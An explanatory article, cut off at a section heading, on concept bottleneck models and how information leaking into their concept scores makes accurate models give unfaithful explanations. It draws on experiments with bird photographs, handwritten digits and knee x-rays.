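# Why accurate concept bottleneck models can give misleading explanations

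## Concept bottleneck models and what their explanations promise

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that first scores an input for a list of concepts that people named in advance, then predicts a label from those scores alone. A CBM for identifying birds might score a photograph for "black wings", "hooked beak" and a hundred or so other attributes, and predict the species from the scores. An ordinary neural network also computes the species from the pixels through layers of numbers, but people can't interpret those numbers directly. In a CBM, each number in one of the layers is the score for a named concept, and the hope is that users can see from these named scores why the model gave its answer.

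Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) write in their survey *What's in the Bottle?* that CBMs pass their predictions through "intermediate, ideally human-understandable concepts". The word "ideally" matters because a score named "black wings" can carry information that has nothing to do with wings, and the model can use that information when it predicts the label from its concept scores. Researchers call this leakage. It often makes the model more accurate, but it makes the explanation false.

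By 2009, researchers had built systems that identified named attributes and used them to recognise faces and animals. Networks that skipped the attributes soon predicted better, and many people concluded that one had to choose between accuracy and readable concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) disputed that conclusion, gave the attribute-based models their present name, and ran the experiments that much of the later work starts from.

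### From photograph to species

Many of those experiments use CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011). Caltech, which hosts the dataset, lists 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, each with 312 yes-or-no attributes. Crowdworkers rather than birders supplied the attributes, with one worker per annotation, and they disagree. One worker might call a belly red that another would call rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the annotation "black wings", they gave that attribute to every crow photograph. They then kept only the 112 attributes that the vote had assigned to at least ten species.

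So the "true" concepts in this version of CUB are facts about species, and a particular photograph may not show them. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) points out that a bird photographed from behind can still have the label "striped breast". A model can only get that label right by inferring it from the rest of the picture, whereas a user would take the score to mean that the model had detected stripes on the breast.

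Here x is the photograph, c is its true concepts and y is its species. The concept encoder, g, turns the photograph into one score per concept, and the label predictor, f, turns the scores into a species. The prediction is therefore f(g(x)). The layer of scores is a bottleneck because f receives nothing else. For CUB, Koh and colleagues built g from Inception-v3, an image network already trained on a general set of other pictures. They made f a single linear layer, so anyone can look up how heavily "black wings" counts towards "crow". A CBM's backbone is the pretrained network whose internal activations it turns into concept scores. Newer models often use CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions, as Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) do in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*.

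There are three standard ways to train the two parts. The concept loss, L_c, measures how far the scores are from the true concepts, and the task loss, L_y, measures how far the predicted label is from the true one.

| Training | What the concept encoder g minimises | What the label predictor f minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | L_c(g(x), c) | L_y(f(c), y) |
| Sequential | L_c(g(x), c) | L_y(f(g(x)), y), with g already finished |
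| Joint | L_y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_c(g(x), c) | the same sum, at the same time |

Under independent training, f learns from the true concepts and receives the encoder's output only at test time. Sequential training lets f adapt to the patterns and mistakes in the encoder's output, but the species labels have no influence on g. Under joint training, an error in the predicted species can change how the encoder scores "black wings". The weight on concept learning is λ. At λ = 0, the model trains as an ordinary network without concept supervision, while a very large λ approaches sequential training. For CUB, Koh and colleagues chose λ = 0.01, which gave the best species accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high.

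The form in which a concept reaches f matters as much as the training. A hard concept is a 0 or a 1. A soft concept is a real number, usually the probability that the concept is present. A logit is the unbounded number that the model converts into that probability. A probability p has the logit ln(p / (1 − p)), so 0.90 becomes about 2.2 and 0.99 about 4.6. As hard concepts, 0.90 and 0.99 are both 1. As soft concepts they differ a little, and as logits they differ by a factor of two. The finer numbers are worth keeping because they record how uncertain the encoder is, which a label predictor can legitimately use, as Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*. In the original CUB experiments, the sequential and joint models passed on logits.

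### Reading the scores and correcting them

A concept bottleneck model gives the user a reason for its prediction. In an example from Lockhart and colleagues, a bird is classified as a parrot because it has a pointed beak and red plumage. The user can also correct the predicted concepts. In an example from Bogani and colleagues, the encoder misses a bird's striped chest and the model names the wrong species. The user switches "striped chest" on, f runs again, and the model gives the right label. Replacing a predicted concept with its true value and observing how the label changes is called an intervention. The term refers here only to changing a number inside the model, not to cause and effect in real birds.

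Interventions on logits need a workaround, because a probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite logit. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the logits in the training data for "present" and the 5th for "absent". They also simulated the user with a program that looked up the true concepts and corrected related ones together, so one query about the wing corrected every wing-colour concept.

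Their results on CUB, as error rates on photographs held back from training, were these.

| Model | Species wrong | Concepts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint CBM | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3%, read out with probes |

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's internal activations; the probes here were linear. The joint model's accuracy was within two and a half percentage points of the ordinary network's, and it got only three or four of the 112 attributes wrong on a typical photograph. Koh and colleagues concluded that a model could have both competitive accuracy and readable concepts. They also reported that interventions substantially improved accuracy on CUB, although the gain was large only after several groups of concepts had been corrected.

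The joint model was the exception. It was the most accurate of the three before correction, but corrections did not improve it. Koh and colleagues suspected that the percentile workaround was the cause, and a joint model that passed on probabilities instead of logits did respond better to corrections, though its species error was higher, at 22.4%. But on their other task, grading arthritis from knee x-rays, which needed no workaround, a joint model with a small λ got slightly worse when the true concepts replaced its predicted ones. They concluded that task accuracy and concept accuracy are not enough to tell how well interventions will work.

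Using a program that always knows the right answer in place of a person is also likely to overstate how well people would do. Bogani and colleagues tested whether seeing and editing a CBM's concepts helps real people, in two studies with 705 participants in total. In one, participants sorted photographs of two similar sparrows with the help of a CBM that had six concepts and identified the right species for eight photographs in ten. People working alone were right 73% of the time. Accuracy was 79% with the model's label, 82% with the label and its concepts, and 83% with concepts they could edit. The differences among the three kinds of help were too small to be statistically significant. About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Excluding them raises that group's accuracy to 86%, just significantly better than the label alone, but people who choose to edit may also try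 harder. In the other study, on fraudulent emails, editing did not improve accuracy.

That is a modest success on a difficult task whose concepts are easy to see. Bogani and colleagues also trained the CBM's two parts independently, the training regime that leaves the least room for leakage.

### Accurate is not the same as faithful

Task accuracy is how often f(g(x)) gives the right species. Concept accuracy is how often the concept scores match the true concepts, usually after rounding each score to yes or no. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the model used to reach its prediction, which neither kind of accuracy measures. For example, if a CBM mistakes a crow for a blackbird because both have black wings and a black breast, the explanation "black wings, black breast" is faithful even though the label is wrong. A model can also get the species and concepts right while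 its explanation gives a false account of how the concepts led to the species. This case causes more trouble because the usual metrics don't reveal the error.

Moreau and colleagues name two conditions that a CBM must meet for its explanations to be faithful. It must detect the concepts accurately, and each score must represent only its own concept. Ordinary training targets only the first condition. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) makes this its central criticism. The concept loss requires that "black wings" can be recovered from the score, but it does not penalise other information in the score. In the worst case, a concept's representation could encode the entire photograph and still satisfy the requirement.

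One can call an explanation dishonest when it misreports what the prediction used, without implying intent. The network is trained to reduce error and doesn't intend its scores to have any particular meaning. The person who named the concepts is the most likely to be misled.

Not everyone thinks faithfulness is the right thing to measure. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) notes in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that the field has no agreed measure of interpretability, and so adds a testable property, "intervenability", to the two accuracies. A model has this property if its predictions improve as a user supplies more true concepts. This is a reasonable test of whether f uses the concepts properly, but it is less clear that it shows a user everything else f uses.

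### Leakage, measured in bits

To state precisely what a score contains beyond its concept, researchers use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Take four species that turn up equally often: the scarlet tanager and the crow, which have black wings, and the summer tanager and the blue jay, which do not. Picking one of four equally likely species takes two yes-or-no questions, so the uncertainty about the species, its entropy H(Y), is 2 bits. Learning whether the bird has black wings cuts the field from four to two and leaves 1 bit, written H(Y | C). The mutual information between wings and species is the difference:

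I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

Suppose a CBM has "black wings" as its only concept, and its soft score is always 0.98 for crows, 0.90 for scarlet tanagers, 0.12 for blue jays and 0.03 for summer tanagers. Every score is right when rounded to yes or no, so concept accuracy is 100%. But each species has a different score, so the score contains 2 bits of information about the species, while the true concept contains only 1. A label predictor that uses the extra bit will name every bird correctly. The model's explanation for "scarlet tanager" is "black wings", which is true of the bird. But crows also have black wings, so this can't be why the model chose scarlet tanager over crow.

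An intervention on this model can turn a correct label into a wrong one even when the user's correction is accurate. If a user sees that the scarlet tanager's wings are indeed black and raises the score for black wings from 0.90 to 1, the model classifies the bird as a crow. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, call this intervention harm. They add that in practice users will correct only a few of many concepts, so a model also has to behave well after partial corrections.

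Leakage is information in a concept's representation that the true value of the concept does not contain. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish two forms and base a numerical score on each. In concepts-task leakage, the kind in the example, a learned concept has more mutual information with the label than the true concept has. In interconcept leakage, learned concepts have more mutual information with each other than the true ones do. We can illustrate this second form by adding the concept "red breast" to the example, which holds for both tanagers and neither of the other species. The true wing and breast concepts are independent across these four species, so they share 0 bits. But the leaky wing score fully determines whether the breast is red, so if the breast score is accurate, the two learned concepts share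 1 bit.

The second concept also makes it possible to identify each of the four species, because wings alone left a bit of uncertainty that no honest use of the concept could remove. A concept set is incomplete if it leaves out something needed to predict the label. Verghese and colleagues write this condition as H(Y | C) > 0. Espinosa Zarlenga instead calls a set incomplete if the input still has information about the label once the concepts are known, meaning that I(Y; X | C) is well above zero. The two definitions agree whenever the photograph determines the species. If the photograph is too blurred for anyone to tell, only the first definition counts the remaining uncertainty against the list of concepts, so the second is a better test of whether improving the list would help.

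Incomplete sets are common, because someone has to think of every relevant concept beforehand and then pay for the annotations. Training also rewards leakage most when concepts are missing, because the missing information has no named score of its own. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues warned in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that soft scores encode more than their concepts, which makes it misleading to interpret predictions through them. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage occurs but holds that some of it is benign, and necessary for accuracy when the concept set is incomplete.

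The answer matters little for birds, but it matters a good deal in a hypothetical case from Parisini and colleagues. A CBM recommends treatment for cancer patients from a biopsy of the tumour, using concepts that pathologists routinely extract from such tissue, such as the tumour's grade, which describes how aggressive it looks under the microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread to other parts of the body, which none of the biopsy concepts covers. If the biopsy data contain any information about the spread, training can encode it in the score for grade, because doing so improves the recommendations.

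The clinician who reads this model's output sees a grade and a recommended treatment, and assumes that the grade explains the treatment. She cannot check the model's judgement about metastases because the output includes no score for them. If she notices that the grade is wrong and corrects it, she also overwrites the information about metastases hidden in the grade's score, and the recommendation may change as though the evidence of spread had disappeared.

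## How a concept score carries information beyond its concept

In the biopsy example, information about metastases gets into the tumour-grade score because training rewards it. Scores can also leak information under sequential training, where the task labels have no influence on the concept encoder. Researchers had suggested sequential training as a remedy for leakage, but when Mahinpei and colleagues tested it in 2021, they found that the scores still leaked, even when the concepts had nothing to do with the task.

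### Odd or even, without the fours and fives

Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment uses MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and the task is to decide whether a digit is odd or even. They chose two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", but used no images of 4s or 5s for training or testing. The images they used had equal numbers of odd and even digits. Both concepts are absent from every image, so a label predictor that received the true concepts would always get the input (0, 0). It would have to give the same answer each time, and it would be right for 50% of the images.

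The concept encoder, a network with two hidden layers of 128 units each, first learned to output a probability for each concept. With the encoder fixed, a second network of the same design learned to predict odd or even from the two probabilities. It classified 69% of the test images correctly. That accuracy on an evenly balanced yes-or-no question requires at least 0.11 bits of information about the answer, and the true concepts contain none.

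Lockhart and colleagues repeated the test with 3 and 4 as the missing digits and got 67.3% accuracy. When they rounded the concept scores to 0 or 1 before passing them to the label predictor, accuracy fell to 50.5%. The extra information was therefore in the part of each score that rounding removes. The label predictor looked up the three training images with the most similar scores, so the effect is unlikely to depend on one kind of network.

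Lockhart and colleagues also ran the test with the 3s and 4s left in, which is more realistic because a model's concepts would normally occur in its data. The two concepts then determine the answer for about two in ten digits, and guessing gets half of the rest right, so a model using only the concepts should score 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%. The rounded scores gave 59.6%. The soft scores gave 64.2%, so they still leaked information, though less than in the test without 3s and 4s.

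In *GlanceNets*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) tried another variant, in which the encoder was trained only on 4s and 5s and then scored all the other digits. A linear label predictor reached about 64% accuracy. They attribute the leakage to a shift in the data, because the encoder is scoring images unlike any it was trained on. When they added a step to their own model that detects unfamiliar images and answers at random for them, accuracy fell to about 51%. This explanation is convincing for their variant, but it can't account for all leakage, because Lockhart and colleagues found leakage without any such shift in the run with no digits missing.

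### What the distance from a boundary reveals

The mechanism is easiest to follow in the simplest kind of encoder, which multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

z = w · x + b, and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The decision boundary is the set of images for which z = 0 and p = 0.5. The encoder classifies the concept as present on one side and absent on the other. Because z is proportional to the distance between the image and the boundary, and p rises with z, the score records how far the image lies from the boundary as well as which side it is on. Rounding the score leaves only the side. In a deeper network the boundary bends and the score tracks distance less exactly, but Mahinpei and colleagues argue that soft scores necessarily encode how the data are spread out along the directions perpendicular to the boundary.

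Lockhart and colleagues built a small dataset that isolates this effect. It has four clusters of points, centred at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is whether a point belongs to one of the two upper clusters. The label is 0 for the clusters at −2 and 1, and 1 for the clusters at −1 and 2. The upper and lower halves each contain one cluster of each label, so knowing the concept doesn't help predict the label, and rounded scores gave 49.5% accuracy. Soft scores gave 85.6%, because within each half the two labels lie at different distances from the boundary. In a version where the concept was absent from every point, like the 4s and 5s, rounded scores gave 47.4% and soft scores gave 98.1%.

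The same thing can happen with digits. Suppose a dataset consists of equal numbers of 6s and 9s, and an encoder scores each image for the concept "is a 4". A handwritten 9 looks more like a 4 than a 6 does, so the encoder might give every 9 a score of 0.10 and every 6 a score of 0.02. Both scores correctly round to "absent", so concept accuracy is 100%. As logits, the scores are about −2.2 and −3.9, so the 6s are nearly twice as far from the boundary. A label predictor that answers "odd" whenever the score is above 0.05 will be right every time.

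A definition in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) fits this case well. It measures leakage as the information that the soft score Ĉ adds about the label Y once the hard value C is known:

I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

Training the encoder for longer may not help. If the scores fell tenfold, to 0.010 and 0.002, a threshold of 0.005 would separate the digits just as well. The leakage stops only if the two scores become indistinguishable, and the closer both get to zero, the less making them so would reduce the concept loss.

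A single concept score can also encode the values of other concepts. In *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) constructed scores by hand for five yes-or-no concepts. A present concept always scored between 0.95 and 1, and an absent one between 0 and 0.05. They divided each range into 16 slots, one for every combination of the other four concepts, and placed each score in the matching slot. Every score is still correct about its own concept, but any one score is enough to work out all five. Because these scores were not learned in training, they show only how much information a score could hold.

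In the odd-or-even experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues traced the extra information in the concept scores to the images' first principal component, the direction in pixel space along which the images vary most. In their selection of digits, an image's position along this direction had a correlation of −0.72 with its score for "is a 4" and −0.67 with its score for "is a 5". (The minus signs mean only that the scores tend to fall as the position rises.) A classifier given only this position could tell odd from even with 86% accuracy. The concept scores roughly encoded this position, which happened to separate odd digits from even ones, and the label predictor learned to use it.

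The 86% depends on the choice of digits. With other digits, or another question about the same digits, the main direction of variation might help little, and the accuracy from leaked information would then be lower. Because of this mechanism, a soft score very likely contains information about the input besides the concept, but whether that information helps with a particular task depends on the data.

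How much extra information the scores carry also depends on the encoder's design. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, each data point has two features and exactly one of three concepts, and the boundary between the labels cuts across the concepts. The true concepts predict the label with 74.5% accuracy. A sequentially trained model reached 95.9%, close to the 99.3% of a network that used the features directly, even though its encoder identified the right concept only 87.0% of the time. A plot of the concept scores showed the original arrangement of the data, only slightly distorted. Changing the encoder's output layer to keep each score between 0 and 1 distorted the arrangement more, and label accuracy dropped to 89.5%. Both models used the same concepts and data, so neither figure measures how well the concepts explain the label.

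### Concepts with no meaning

The scores for 4 and 5 might help predict odd and even because those concepts are loosely related to the task. To test this, Mahinpei and colleagues replaced them with random concepts that had no human meaning. They used images of 0, 1, 6 and 7, each with 784 pixels. For each concept, they drew a random coefficient between 0 and 1 for every pixel, multiplied each pixel's value by its coefficient and added up the results. The concept was "true" of an image if this sum fell below a cut-off drawn at random from the range of sums in the training images. Geometrically, the cut-off defines a hyperplane, a flat boundary that divides the space of possible images in two.

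They trained an encoder to predict these concepts, then trained a label predictor to tell odd from even using the encoder's soft scores. For comparison, they trained label predictors on the hard version of the same concepts. These are the average accuracies over ten runs.

| Random concepts | Hard | Soft | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% | 6.3 |
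| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% | 8.4 |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% | 9.4 |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% | 11.5 |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% | 14.1 |

A label predictor using soft scores for 100 meaningless concepts came within seven points of the 99% reached by a similar network that worked directly from the pixels. Each score gives the image's position along one more direction, and with enough directions the label predictor can reconstruct much of what matters in the image. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a related result for random projections of a backbone.

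The hard column also rises, and Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that even hard concepts can encode more information than people intend. A hundred yes-or-no answers, each about which side of a different boundary an image lies on, can locate the image fairly precisely, just as a series of higher-or-lower answers can locate a number between 1 and 1,000.

However, all the random coefficients are positive, so every sum largely measures how much ink the digit contains, and each concept is close to "has less than a certain amount of ink". A 0 usually takes more ink than a 1, so these concepts are probably related to odd and even among the four digits in the experiment. That would explain some of the hard accuracy. The gap between the columns is better evidence, because any real connection between ink and the label helps the hard version too.

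Researchers have since disagreed about whether to call the hard result leakage. Parisini and colleagues hold that a hard, independently trained CBM has no leakage by definition. They compare each learned concept with its true value, so anything the true values jointly reveal doesn't count as leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues are concerned with what a person means by the concept, and a person who names a hundred attributes may not realise that together they identify the image. Both positions are reasonable, and they are compatible because they define leakage differently.

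Rounding can also let extra information through when the label predictor is trained on the encoder's hard outputs instead of the true concepts. If an encoder regularly mistakes 9s for 4s, its hard score for "is a 4" is partly a score for "is a 9", and a label predictor trained on that score can exploit the mistake. Under independent training, the label predictor can't learn to do this because it sees only the true concepts. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) starts from the premise that hard models also need a fix for leakage.

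### Why uncorrelated scores still leak

When a concept's score contains information about other things, separating the scores seems a natural remedy. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) introduces a network layer that does this. The layer rescales its outputs, removes the correlations between them, and rotates the result so that particular axes line up with named concepts, leaving any other axes unnamed.

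Correlation, however, measures only how well a straight line describes the relation between two variables. Let u be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let v = u². The average of u is 0, and so is the average of u × v, so the correlation between u and v is zero. Yet u determines v, and the two share 0.92 bits of mutual information. If u were one concept's score and v were another concept, decorrelation would change nothing, and a nonlinear label predictor could still compute v from u.

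Mahinpei and colleagues tested concept whitening on the digits 1 to 6, where the task was to decide whether a digit is less than 4. They aligned one axis with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2", and left "is a 3" without an axis. Most training runs aligned only one of the two concepts well, so they examined a run that aligned both. That run passed all three checks that Chen and colleagues had used for purity, including low correlation between the axes. Mahinpei and colleagues then trained a new network to identify the concepts from the output of a single axis. It could predict any of the three concepts with over 95% accuracy from any axis, named or unnamed. Always answering "no" would be right about 83% of the time, since each concept holds for roughly one digit in six, but accuracy over 95% is still far too high for a pure concept.

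Part of the explanation is that variables can be uncorrelated but still dependent. Another part is that each axis in this layer outputs a grid of numbers, one for each region of the image. The purity checks reduce this grid to a single number, which may well be pure even when the grid is not.

This second explanation is limited in the paper's own network because the final layer received only the average of each grid, so the new network had more information than the label predictor did. The final layer's weights were also misleading. "Is a 1" and "is a 2" matter equally for deciding whether a digit is less than 4, but their axes had weights of 0.874 and 0.056. Someone who read these weights as an explanation would conclude that the model relies on 1s and hardly at all on 2s.

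That comes from one training run, and the model may have recognised 2s through the unnamed axes instead. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues provide broader support, having compared several families of models on three datasets. They found that the concepts from whitening were at least as impure as those from methods that use no concept labels. They reduced each grid to a single number for this comparison, so the grids can't be the only problem.

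### What a useful score is evidence of

Mahinpei and colleagues warn that a concept may be unconnected with the label even when a CBM's label predictor does well and relies heavily on that concept's score. This matters because people often judge a list of concepts by how well a CBM performs with it. Suppose a model diagnoses Parkinson's disease from movement sensors, with "increased tremors" as a concept. Even if the predicted probability of increased tremors is an excellent guide to the diagnosis, tremors and Parkinson's may not be correlated in the data. The score could be predictive because of something else in the sensor readings. Doctors know from other evidence that tremor is a symptom of Parkinson's, but someone who uses a CBM to discover which concepts matter has no such evidence.

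The warning applies equally to sequential models. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes sequential training as a "zero-leakage protocol" because the task loss cannot reach the encoder, but the task loss could not reach the encoder in the digit experiment either, and the scores still leaked. On CUB, a model trained this way identified the species correctly for 72.09% of photographs with 16 concepts and 73.75% with 112. The paper takes the small difference as a sign that a few well-chosen concepts contain most of what the task needs. That may be true, but the accuracies can't establish it if the scores are soft.

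Parisini and colleagues cite the 2021 work to claim that sequential models leak about as much as joint ones. The 2021 experiments show that sequential models leak, but they don't directly compare how much the two types leak. The jointly trained CBMs in that paper solve a different task from the sequential ones, a toy problem with three variables.

A better test of whether a concept matters is to train a label predictor on the true concepts and compare its accuracy with that of a predictor trained on the soft scores. In the digit experiment, the true concepts would have given 50% accuracy, which would have exposed the problem. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest treating a large gap between soft and hard concepts as a sign that the concept list needs work. In their invented example, customers at a fruit stall buy acidic grapefruit and small apples. About half of all grapefruit and half of all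 apples sell, so the hard concepts "is a grapefruit" and "is an apple" don't help predict sales. Soft scores for the same concepts might predict sales well if they also reflected weight and acidity. Someone who knows the fruit trade could then replace the two concepts with "is an acidic grapefruit" and "is a small apple", which predict sales perfectly and describe the real reason the fruit sells.

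## How training for the task adds hidden information to concepts

In the odd-or-even experiment, the extra information reached the concept scores by accident, because the encoder was trained without the task labels. Under joint training, the label predictor's errors also train the encoder, so the encoder can learn to add whatever information the label predictor is missing to its scores.

Parisini and colleagues identify four main causes of leakage. Training may put too little weight on the concepts, the concept set may be incomplete, the concept representations may have more capacity than the concepts need, or the label predictor may be too simple to express how the concepts determine the label.

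### What the joint loss rewards

Both losses in the joint objective, L_y + λL_c, are usually cross-entropies, or minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. Suppose the CBM whose only concept is "black wings" is given equal numbers of crows and scarlet tanagers, which all have black wings. If the encoder scores every bird 0.98, the label predictor can't distinguish the species, so the lowest task loss it can reach is ln 2, or about 0.69, by giving each species a probability of one half.

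Now suppose the score for tanagers falls to 0.90. The concept loss for a tanager rises from 0.02 to 0.11, an average increase of about 0.04 over both species. The label predictor can now separate the species and reduce the task loss from 0.69 to nearly zero. The total loss therefore falls if 0.04λ is less than 0.69, which is true for any λ below about 16. Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01 for CUB. At that weight, the leak adds 0.0004 to the weighted concept loss and reduces the task loss by more than a thousand times as much. Concept accuracy is still 100% because 0.90 rounds to "present".

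A more general argument starts from an encoder that has finished learning the concepts. It sits at a minimum of the concept loss, where the slope is zero, so a small shift δ in the scores costs only about ½hδ², where h is the curvature of the concept loss. The same shift lowers the task loss by about gδ, where g is the slope of the task loss. Minimising −gδ + ½λhδ² gives

δ = g / (λh).

Halving λ therefore doubles the shift, as long as the shift is small enough for the approximation to hold. A large λ makes the shift small, but no finite λ makes it zero unless g is zero.

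The size of g depends on how much the task loss can still fall. With only the true concepts, the average task loss can't go below H(Y | C), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the concepts are known. With the whole photograph, it could fall to H(Y | X). If the photograph determines the concepts, the difference between the two is I(Y; X | C), which Espinosa Zarlenga uses to define an incomplete concept set. So the more the concept set leaves out, the more leakage can lower the loss. In the example with four species, leakage can lower it by one bit when "black wings" is the only concept, but can't lower it at all once "red breast" is added.

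Even a complete set of concepts leaves some incentive to leak information, because encoders make mistakes that leaked information can make up for. Moreau and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this in jointly trained multimodal CBMs. Concepts that the model detected poorly leaked significantly more information about the task than those it detected moderately or very well. Alternatively, training for the task may have made the model worse at detecting those concepts.

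Sometimes that pressure lowers concept accuracy. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) built a model that computes each concept score from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels. They trained one version on the concepts alone and another jointly. A linear probe could name the species from the first version's scores for 43% of photographs and from the second's for 55%, but concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%. A user who checked concept accuracy would notice that drop, but would find no such drop in Koh and colleagues' joint model, which got slightly fewer concepts wrong than their sequential one.

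### Removing a concept that the task needs

Mahinpei and colleagues built a small problem that shows what joint training does with an incomplete set of concepts. They drew three numbers, x, y and z, independently from a normal distribution centred on zero. The three concepts are whether each number is positive, and the label is whether at least two are positive. The model receives seven features computed from the numbers, such as x + sin x and x² + y² + z².

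They then trained a CBM jointly with only two concepts, "x is positive" and "y is positive". These determine the label when they agree, but half the time they disagree, and the label then depends entirely on z. The true values of the two concepts therefore allow at most 75% accuracy and an AUC of 0.875. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network trained on the true values reached exactly these figures. (Mahinpei and colleagues put the highest possible accuracy at about 83%, but that seems to be a mistake.) The joint CBM reached an AUC of 0.999.

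The label predictor received only the two concept scores, so its information about z had to come from them. Each score predicted "z is positive" with an AUC of about 0.75, although the true values of x and y contain no information about z. The scores also still predicted their own concepts well, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98.

Mahinpei and colleagues repeated the training with five values of λ between 0.001 and 10. For every λ up to 0.1, the model with the missing concept was more than 90% accurate. At the largest values, its accuracy dropped well below that of an ordinary network, as one would expect from a model that has to rely more on its two named concepts.

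Some leakage remained even when the model had all three concepts. Each score predicted its own concept almost perfectly, but it also predicted each of the other two with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.67. This is probably because the label depends on all three concepts, so a score that shifts towards the label also becomes correlated with the other two.

An obvious remedy is to give the model a spare unit with no concept attached, in the hope that it will hold the missing information. Researchers call a CBM with such units a hybrid model. Mahinpei and colleagues tried this with one spare unit, which predicted "z is positive" with an average AUC of 0.4 and a spread of 0.4 between runs. They correctly conclude that the unit did not consistently align with the missing concept, but the average probably understates how informative the unit was. An AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, with the direction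 reversed, and training does not favour either direction for an unlabelled unit. With so wide a spread, the unit must have captured a good deal about z in at least some runs.

The two labelled scores are better evidence against the remedy. With the spare unit added, they still predicted "z is positive" with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69, only a little below the 0.75 they had reached without it. The task loss depends on whether information about z reaches the label predictor, not on which unit carries it, so training doesn't reward the encoder for removing that information from the labelled scores once the spare unit has it. In some runs the spare unit also picked up information about x and y, which made its own meaning unclear.

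### One concept in place of ten

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) went further in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* by training models with only one concept. They did this for each of the ten clinical concepts in Koh and colleagues' arthritis-grading task, and compared the models with a label predictor that received the concept's true value. The figures are root-mean-square errors in the predicted grade, so lower is better.

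| What the label predictor receives | Error with one concept (lowest to highest of ten) | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Scores, independent training | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Scores, sequential training | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Scores, joint training | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |

A joint model with one concept did nearly as well as a joint model with ten. The single concept that gave the joint model its lowest error, 0.44, was one of the two least useful when its true value was supplied, giving an error of 0.80. Anyone who used the joint models to find the most important clinical sign would therefore have picked one of the least useful.

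The table also compares joint and sequential training directly, which Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments did not. The sequential models did slightly better than the true values for nine of the ten concepts, which fits the accidental leakage in the digit experiments. The joint models did far better than the sequential ones, so at least on this task, most of the leakage under joint training came from the training objective.

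### Where the encoder looks

Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's output, to find which parts of a bird photograph determine a concept score. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird. The maps for "leg colour" missed the leg under each of the three methods they tried. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports similar maps and adds that a model can predict a concept such as bill length even when the relevant body part isn't visible.

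This evidence is weak on its own. Margeloiu and colleagues show only a few saliency maps, and they warn that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks. The maps also look much the same for joint and independent models, so the joint loss can't explain them.

The labels are a more likely cause. CUB's majority vote gave every image of a species the same concept labels, so an encoder that recognises the species can get every concept right without looking at any of the parts. The concept loss rewards this even without the task loss. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) therefore cautions against concluding that CBMs can't learn from the right features until someone has tested them on datasets with separate concept labels for each image.

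Saralajew and colleagues made such a test without saliency methods. Because each score in their model comes from one small patch, they could check whether that patch lay near the right part of the bird. With majority-voted labels, it did for 80% of the head concepts that they could check and only 18% of the body concepts. The model was often using the head, which is distinctive for many species, to decide what the wings and tail looked like. With the original labels for each photograph, the figures were 59% for heads and 46% for bodies. That is a real improvement, but the patch was still near the right part for only 8% of tail concepts and 4% of leg concepts.

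An encoder that uses the wrong part of the image also makes human corrections less useful. If the score for "curved beak" tracks the species instead of the beak's shape, the label predictor learns to treat the score as evidence of the species. A person who looks at the beak and corrects the score is then supplying information about its shape, which the label predictor didn't learn to use.

### Birds labelled one photograph at a time

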